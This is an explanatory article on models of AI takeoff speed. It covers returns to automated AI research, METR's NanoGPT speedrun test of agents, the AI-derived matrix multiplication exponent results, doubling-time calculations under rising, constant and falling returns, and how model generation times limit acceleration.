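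Most takeoff models describe the state of technology with a single number, A. In the apple-picking model, two equally efficient programs can differ in how many low apples they have left. An agent will find more to improve in a program that only people have worked on than in one that other agents have already worked on. A measured return to AI research therefore depends on who did the earlier work as well as on A.

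### Three generations

To model a feedback loop, Cunningham and Shetty let the harvest make the next robot taller. Each generation picks everything it can reach, and the reach of the next one is:

z(t+1) = b × (a(t) − a₀)

Here a(t) is the total number of apples picked so far, a₀ is the number a lab needs before it can build any useful agent, and b is how much reach each additional apple adds. If f(z) is the density of apples at height z, a small increase in reach, Δz, yields f(z) × Δz new apples. These raise the next generation's reach by b × f(z) × Δz. Without human help, progress sustains itself if b × f(z) is above 1.

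For example, suppose a lab spends $1 million a month on agents and releases a new generation every three months. The first generation's band of apples is worth a 6% improvement in efficiency. In every generation, the first month yields half of the new band, the second month a third and the last month a sixth. The table gives the percentage gain in each month, without compounding:

| Size of new bands | b × f(z) | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
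|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Shrinking | 0.5 | 3, 2, 1 | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 |
| Growing | 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 6, 4, 2 | 12, 8, 4 |

Returns fall by two-thirds within every generation, but from one generation to the next they can hold steady, fall or rise. In the idea production function, equal bands correspond to a β of zero, shrinking bands to a positive β and growing bands to a negative β.

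A study of one generation can't distinguish the patterns, because the first three months are the same in every row. Comparing the months just before and after a release doesn't distinguish them either, because even with shrinking bands, the monthly gain rises from 1% to 1.5% when the second generation arrives.

Shrinking bands also don't rule out a software intelligence explosion. In the example, progress would still accelerate if each generation finished its band in less than half the time the previous one took.

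Recombination could make the bands grow, since each harvest gives researchers more ideas to combine. Cunningham and Shetty leave this out, but their equations allow for another source of growth. If people have already picked 80% of the apples at some height, agents that reach it find only 20% left. Above height 1, where people can't reach, all the apples remain. Nobody knows how dense they are there, but if they are as dense as lower down, the same increase in reach brings in five times as many.

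### A week or a month of work

Cunningham and Shetty rely mostly on individual cases for evidence that agents stall. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend two days speeding up the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, which gave an improvement of about 11%. Karpathy had missed these changes when tuning the program by hand, but didn't consider them novel research.

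Cunningham and Shetty say that, on a very loose reading of the evidence, agents could add about a month of professional effort to a well-studied problem before stalling. Elsewhere in the paper they put it at about a week. The week is better supported, because the only direct estimate they quote, from Greenblatt, is that AI made between a few days' and a bit over a week's progress on one task.

Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, observes that an agent can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. If that is right, the main benefit of a new generation should be that it can do tasks that earlier ones couldn't. METR's (2026) review of capability metrics cites one study in which newer models improved mainly in this way, and another, on cyberattacks, in which they also became more efficient.

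### METR's test on NanoGPT

In July 2026, METR published a small version of a test that could show whether returns to research rise with AI capability. It gave several generations of AI the same research problem. The problem came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two.

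METR started six AI models from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on computing time for experiments. METR then retested the results, because training times vary from run to run and an agent that keeps its best score will appear to make progress by luck.

METR also estimated how much it costs people to make the same progress. Two leading contestants recalled spending 142 hours on six changes that together cut training time by 9.8%. METR combined this with an AI's estimates for all the records and settled on about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% reduction. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it makes as much progress as people would for the same money.

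GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero because their apparent gains disappeared on retesting. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. At $150 an hour, the longest horizon is worth only about three days of human work. A month of work at METR's rate would have saved about 10%.

The small gains may be partly due to the starting program, which already included some improvements by AI. The apple-picking model predicts that this would leave fewer low apples for later agents. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs". One exception was a faster method of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by measuring how long each training step took.

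The horizons also depend heavily on the estimated cost of human progress. If people could save 1% for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would drop to $120. If the same saving cost them $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400.

The point at which gains flatten did differ between models. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stalled almost immediately, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were still improving after thousands of dollars of spending. These newer models gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of spending, so if one improvement cost $1,000, the next of the same size cost $2,000 and the one after that $4,000. Their returns fell more gradually than in the apple-picking model, where each doubling adds less than the last once agents have picked most of the low apples. The newer models may be able to reach some apples slowly that would otherwise seem completely out of reach.

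### Which pattern the data can show

All six models started from the same program, so each model's total gain shows how far it could reach, and the difference between two generations' gains is the size of the new band. The results show that returns fall within a generation and that newer models can reach further, but they can't show whether the bands are equal, shrinking or growing.

That would take at least three new bands of measurable size. METR has one run per model, and its two best models come from different companies, so the half-point difference between them may have little to do with their generation. Labs also used more computing power and a great deal of human research to build the newer models. Even a clear pattern of growing bands wouldn't show that AI could produce the next generation by itself.

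The human records cover a longer period and show a different pattern. Early contestants mostly imported known techniques, and each 1% improvement cost them about $200. By early 2025, contestants had used up the easy imports and had to invent more of their improvements, and the cost rose to about $2,500. It stayed at about that level while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which implies a β of about zero over that range.

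This looks like one rich band followed by a poorer one with steady returns. METR doubts that the effort needed for each improvement would stay constant over a wider range, and its estimates of people's hours are rough. The two contestants said that their tools and intuition had improved while ideas became harder to find, so their growing ability could have hidden a positive β.

### Why intelligence extends an agent's reach

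Whether a smarter agent can reach higher depends on what it can work out about improvements that nobody has tried. In the unfinished draft *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham pictures all possible designs as points on a landscape. A researcher can find out how good a design is only by testing it, and wants to find the best one in as few tests as possible.

If the quality of each design is unrelated to that of any other, past tests give no information about which design to try next, so a smarter AI would choose no better than a simple one. Cunningham points out the odd implication that a caveman would be as likely to invent the Transformer as a software engineer. AI could still speed up progress by reducing the resources each test requires.

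In a rugged landscape, similar designs perform similarly, but the performance of distant designs is unrelated. A simple rule for extrapolating from the nearest tests therefore works as well as any other method. Intelligence matters most when a deeper pattern connects distant designs, as in protein folding.

For example, suppose a lab can choose among a thousand values for one training setting. Three exact tests are enough to locate the best value if the error follows a parabola, but the lab has to test all thousand values if their errors are unrelated. When good ideas are related to one another, AI can therefore save the most money where tests are expensive, as in large training runs. For this reason, Cunningham disagrees with the view that AI will only be useful where tests are cheap.

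A new generation of AI opens a new band only if it can recognise relationships that the previous one missed. Cunningham thinks algorithms have many such relationships. The agents on NanoGPT made little use of them. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its program, but most were different combinations of the same few settings. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that agents are good at improving on approaches similar to their current one and worse at finding promising approaches that are very different. If so, returns could rise sharply when a generation learns to find those approaches, and fall again once it has optimised them.

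### Matrix multiplication

In a recent case from mathematics, AI opened a new band and then found where it ended. Multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω arithmetic operations, and mathematicians spent decades trying to find ω, the smallest possible exponent. The ordinary method has an exponent of 3. Volker Strassen reduced it to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 the best known exponent had fallen to about 2.371 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

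All the improvements to the matrix multiplication exponent in the past 40 years used one technique, the laser method, and the gains had become tiny. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues used AI to refine the method further and lowered the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177 (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*).

OpenAI's AI then found a different approach. It brought the exponent below 2.258 in late September and to 9/4, or 2.25, on October 2. The total reduction was about 750 times as large as the one in August. The proof combined established tools, including some of Strassen's, with new ones, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026). *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) re-proved the result and showed that its ingredients couldn't lower the exponent further.

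This left open whether another approach could do better, and many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2. On November 24, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can beat 9/4.

The series of records shows how poorly recent progress can predict what a more capable system will find. The tiny gains up to August gave no hint of the jump that followed, nor did the jump indicate that the exponent could go no lower. These results don't measure the returns to research in AI training, because the exponent describes how the required computation grows for extremely large matrices and the records don't include the effort behind each step.

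## How much takeoff speed depends on whether returns rise

The models described so far include different factors in r, and only a few allow r to keep rising as AI gets more capable.

| Model | What r contains | What more capable AI does to r | What makes r fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant growth models | λ/β, where β depends on the stock of ideas | Can keep raising it if search keeps up with the number of combinations | The cost of testing ideas and the rarity of very good ones |
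| Epoch AI's historical estimates | λ/β alone | Nothing, by assumption | Nothing in the equation, though fixed compute would lower the estimates |
| Davidson's 2023 model | λ/β, separately for hardware and software | Nothing; AI adds research effort | Approaching physical limits |
| Forethought (Davidson and Houlden) | λ/β, the gain from smarter models, and the weight of researchers relative to compute | Raises it once, to a higher constant | Approaching the effective limit |
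| AI Futures Project | Improvement in research taste relative to idea difficulty | Sets a higher constant, with a temporary rise while AI replaces people | Limits on taste |
| Tadepalli | The smaller of the efficiency return and the capability return | Raises it for a while as AI takes over tasks | Whichever return is lower becoming the bottleneck |
| Cunningham and colleagues | The research return and two elasticities | May raise it from one generation to the next | Scarce inputs and components near their ceilings |
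| Cunningham and Shetty | The size of each new band of improvements relative to the last | Gives one jump per generation, and rising returns only if the bands grow | Shrinking bands |

The definitions of r differ between rows, so 1.2 in one row doesn't mean the same as 1.2 in another. It is still unclear whether the true value is above or below 1. The median r in Tadepalli's simulations is 0.99, slightly below the 1.07 that the central inputs give, because r is the smaller of two uncertain numbers.

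### Three paths through one equation

Davidson and Houlden's model for Forethought reduces to a rule for how long each doubling of AI software takes:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The parameter p measures how strongly the pace of research responds to extra researchers. At the central value of 0.3, doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress 23% faster (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). If r is 1.2, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1), or −0.05, so each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the one before.

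This reference's own calculation uses the rule to compare paths on which r rises, stays constant or falls. The first doubling takes 0.375 months, or about 11 days, because Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation makes progress eight times as fast. On the falling path, r drops from their median starting value of 1.2 to zero over ten tenfold improvements, or 33.2 doublings, which is about 0.036 per doubling. Ten is the rough distance to the limit that they use when estimating r, while the median in their simulations is eleven. None of the models gives a rate at which r might rise, so the rising path adds the same 0.036 per doubling.

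| Starting r | Path of r | Months to 5 doublings (32-fold) | Months to 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Months to 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Rising | 1.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 1.2 | Constant | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 1.2 | Falling | 1.8 | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| 0.8 | Rising | 2.0 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| 0.8 | Constant | 2.1 | 4.8 | 12.8 |
| 0.8 | Falling | 2.1 | 6.0 | about 420 |

A doubling here means any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many AI researchers. Twenty doublings would take five years at the recent pace, so even the 12.8 months in the fifth row would be very fast.

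If r starts at 1.2, whether it then rises or falls makes little difference at first. After ten doublings, the two cases are only 12 days apart. After twenty, the falling case has taken almost twice as long as the rising one, and its doublings now take 26 days each, compared with three days in the rising case. Thirty doublings, a billion-fold improvement, take 5.2 months if r rises, 7.1 months if it stays constant, and more than 12 years if it falls, because in the falling case software is by then close to its limit.

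Whether r rises matters more when it starts below 1. With a constant r of 0.8, each doubling takes about 5% longer than the last. If r rises from 0.8 instead, progress slows for about six doublings and then speeds up, but no doubling is faster than the first until the fifteenth, by which time software has improved 16,000-fold. Rising returns save five months over twenty doublings in this case, compared with less than one month when r starts at 1.2.

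The 420 months in the last row are partly due to the assumption that r falls by 0.036 with each doubling. Starting from 0.8, r then reaches zero after only 22 doublings. If the limit stays 33 doublings away and r falls more gradually, reaching zero there, twenty doublings take 39 months. The drop from 1.2 may also be too steep. Davidson and Houlden measure the distance to the limit in doublings of training efficiency, but they count each of these as two doublings of software. The limit is then about 66 software doublings away, and the falling path from 1.2 takes 6.4 months instead of 8.7.

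The assumption that compute is fixed also becomes less plausible on any path that takes years. In the extended model that Cunningham and colleagues describe, more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. Together, the software loop and these economic loops can be strong enough to accelerate progress even when the software loop alone is too weak. A lab whose software progress had slowed after a year would probably have new data centres by then.

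### Why a fall in r matters more than an equal rise

A falling r can change takeoff speed more than a rising r can, because the rule depends on 1/r. As r falls towards zero, 1/r grows without limit and doublings can become arbitrarily slow. As r rises, 1/r can only shrink towards zero, where ideas stop getting harder to find and each doubling takes 19% less time than the last. Even if that were true from the first day, twenty doublings would take 2.0 months.

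The rising path is a modest version of the claim that capability expands the adjacent possible. If p is fixed and r rises from 1.2 to 1.9 over twenty doublings, β falls from 0.25 to 0.16 but stays positive. The strongest recombinant growth models have a negative β, which no positive r can represent. A β of −0.1 throughout would shorten the time for twenty doublings to about 1.5 months.

If the same rise in r came from smarter researchers instead, β would stay at 0.25, p would rise, and twenty doublings would take 4.3 months rather than 4.6, a difference of only about ten days. The cause of the rise matters more for predicting whether r will keep rising.

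A higher p also makes any change in r matter more. At p = 0.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, the three paths that start at r = 1.2 take 3.2, 4.2 and 11.1 months, so the slowest takes more than three times as long as the fastest.

### The initial speed-up

All of these times are proportional to the length of the first doubling. Davidson and Houlden consider initial speed-ups from 2-fold to 32-fold. With a constant r of 1.2, twenty doublings would take 22 months with a 2-fold speed-up and 1.4 months with a 32-fold one. This difference is far larger than the one between rising and falling returns. Software returns also mattered less for takeoff speed than several other inputs in Davidson's 2023 model.

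Such a speed-up could come from AI doing the work of millions of researchers, according to an estimate by Chan and colleagues. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a person up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's compute could do the work of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than current AI.

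Leading labs employ thousands of researchers, so even the low end of this range, two million, would be roughly a thousandfold increase. With p at 0.3, a thousand times as many researchers make progress about eight times as fast (1,000^0.3 ≈ 8), which matches the median speed-up that Davidson and Houlden chose. This is a single jump and doesn't require r to rise. Ord makes a similar point about danger, noting that if AI made research ten times as fast, the world would go through a decade of AI progress every year even if the shape of the curve never changed.

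### Reaching a tenfold pace without a jump

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress could accelerate if full automation gave no initial speed-up. They average the three historical estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.39. The calculation then goes as follows:

- Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or 1.31.
- Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the last.
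- The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings.
- If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent data suggest, the total is about 17 months.

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Much of this acceleration comes from the high λ. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas duplicated work would make it less than double. Most growth models rule out a λ above 1. With a λ of 0.6 and the same r, each doubling would raise the growth rate by only 12%, and progress would take about three years, or twenty doublings, to become ten times as fast.

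The result also depends on r staying constant, and a fall in r would change it much more than a rise. If r rose by 0.036 with each doubling, as on the rising path above, the pace would reach ten times its starting level about a month and a half sooner. If r fell by the same amount with each doubling, the pace would never reach that level. It would peak at a little under six times the starting pace after 11 doublings, when r dropped below 1, and then decline.

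Chan and colleagues leave out shortages of compute and data, and acknowledge that r must eventually fall below 1. The range of plausible values for r already extends below 1 in two of the three subfields. They also point out that economists have tested equations like this one against technologies that grow by a few percent a year, while an explosion would involve far higher rates.

### How the choice of scale can make returns look as if they rise

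All the calculations so far measure software by its efficiency or by an equivalent number of researchers. Other measures of AI progress have less natural units. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose strength has grown roughly linearly in Elo points. Elo is the logarithm of a measure based on the odds of winning, and the same programs have improved exponentially on that measure.

This affects whether returns appear to rise. Take the constant case with r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, where each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.05:

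dA/dt = k A^1.05

Now measure progress by B, the natural logarithm of A. The same history becomes:

dB/dt = k e^(0.05 B)

On the first scale, a 1% rise in A always makes progress 1.05% faster. On the second, a 1% rise in B makes progress 0.05 × B percent faster, which is 0.5% when B is 10 and 1% when B is 20. An economist using A would report constant returns, while a colleague using B would report returns that started near zero and kept rising, even though they would agree on the date of every event.

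Some changes of scale don't cause this problem. If researchers used A² instead of A, β and capability conversion would both halve and r would stay the same. But indices of general AI capability are often close to logarithmic in compute, so progress can look steady on the original index but exponential if the index is exponentiated first, as Cunningham and colleagues do. A claim of rising returns should therefore specify the scale. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the time or resources needed to reach the same concrete milestones.

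Ord shows that whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date depends less on the scale, because if A becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. But an infinite measurement need not mean unlimited intelligence. The average time an AI works before making a mistake becomes infinite once its success rate reaches 100%. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this, so it could in principle become infinite while the AI still lacked abilities that METR's tasks don't test.

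### Accelerating forever without reaching infinity

If r is constant and above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, but growth can also accelerate forever without A reaching infinity at any date. In Ord's example, dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate equals log A, so each doubling of A adds the same amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. Starting from 10, A reaches about 500 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three. A eventually outgrows every exponential but remains finite at every date.

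Such an equation could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew, for example by learning from the others. Ord thinks the conditions are narrow in a continuous model, since a little duplicated work or growing difficulty would violate them.

Whether A reaches infinity at a finite date depends on the total time that all further gains will take, including gains far beyond any yet observed. Slow progress now can give way to much faster progress later, and fast progress can slow down. Ord concludes that measuring returns over a finite period cannot confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the equation. For example, if A grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²). That growth accelerates forever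 without A ever becoming infinite, though the first few months might look like the start of a singularity.

The calculation of the three paths shows that early data are little help in predicting even a much nearer future. Starting from an r of 1.2, five doublings take about 53 days if r is rising and 54 if it is falling. No lab could measure its progress precisely enough to detect a one-day difference, but by the thirtieth doubling the two cases are years apart. Ord still counts a measured r above 1 as some evidence of an explosion, but he recommends also looking at how returns have been changing and how much faster labs could build each new system.

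### The time needed to build a successor

The doubling-time rule treats improvement as continuous, but in practice a lab has to finish a better AI before that AI can do any research. Ord therefore emphasizes the generation time, which has to shrink towards zero fast enough for growth to reach infinity at a finite date.

He illustrates this with a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers takes over improving them. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the times are 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and then 3 months for every doubling after that. Growth speeds up for less than four years and is then exponential at a steady rate.

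Some ways of improving AI are much faster than others. An AI agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. Changes to the main training process take months. Training runs at leading labs can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. A new technology for manufacturing chips can take decades.

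This is a serious problem for the paths above, where the first doubling takes 11 days. With a constant r of 1.2, software would double about nine times during a single three-month training run. Under the rule, each of those doublings immediately improves the AI researchers working on the next one.

Adding a delay to the calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the AI researchers stay at the level of the last model for three months while their discoveries accumulate, and the next model then includes all of them. From a starting r of 1.2, twenty doublings take:

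| Path of r | Months with continuous improvement | Months with a new model every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Constant | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| Falling | 8.7 | 12.9 |

The delay adds about four months in each case. The first new model brings 5.4 doublings if r is rising, 5.3 if it is constant and 5.2 if it is falling, so the lab would learn almost nothing about how r is changing from its first quarter of automated research. Rising returns would later bring larger gains from each model, not quicker releases. This version is also generous, since a lab can't easily add discoveries from the last week of a training run to that run's model.

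There may be a limit on how much any one model can improve on the last. If that limit were five doublings, the rising and constant cases would both take exactly a year. The lab's AI researchers would find ideas faster and faster, but the models would improve at the same rate as before. Ord considers this kind of outcome quite plausible. Progress would first accelerate as AI shortens each generation, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once generations can't get any shorter, and finally level off as software approaches its limits.

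Labs can partly avoid the delay. Chan and colleagues mention improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run and using more efficient algorithms to shorten the run itself, but find it unclear how far either approach can go. Davidson and Houlden argue that their estimate of the initial speed-up already allows for training time. In their variant where training runs keep getting shorter, with r constant at 1.2, the pace doubles after 21 doublings of software instead of 20. The difference is this small because the variant has no minimum length for a training run.

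A minimum generation time of a week would barely affect the first few doublings in any of these cases, but with a minimum of three months, most of the difference between constant and rising returns would not show for half a year. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading labs to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.
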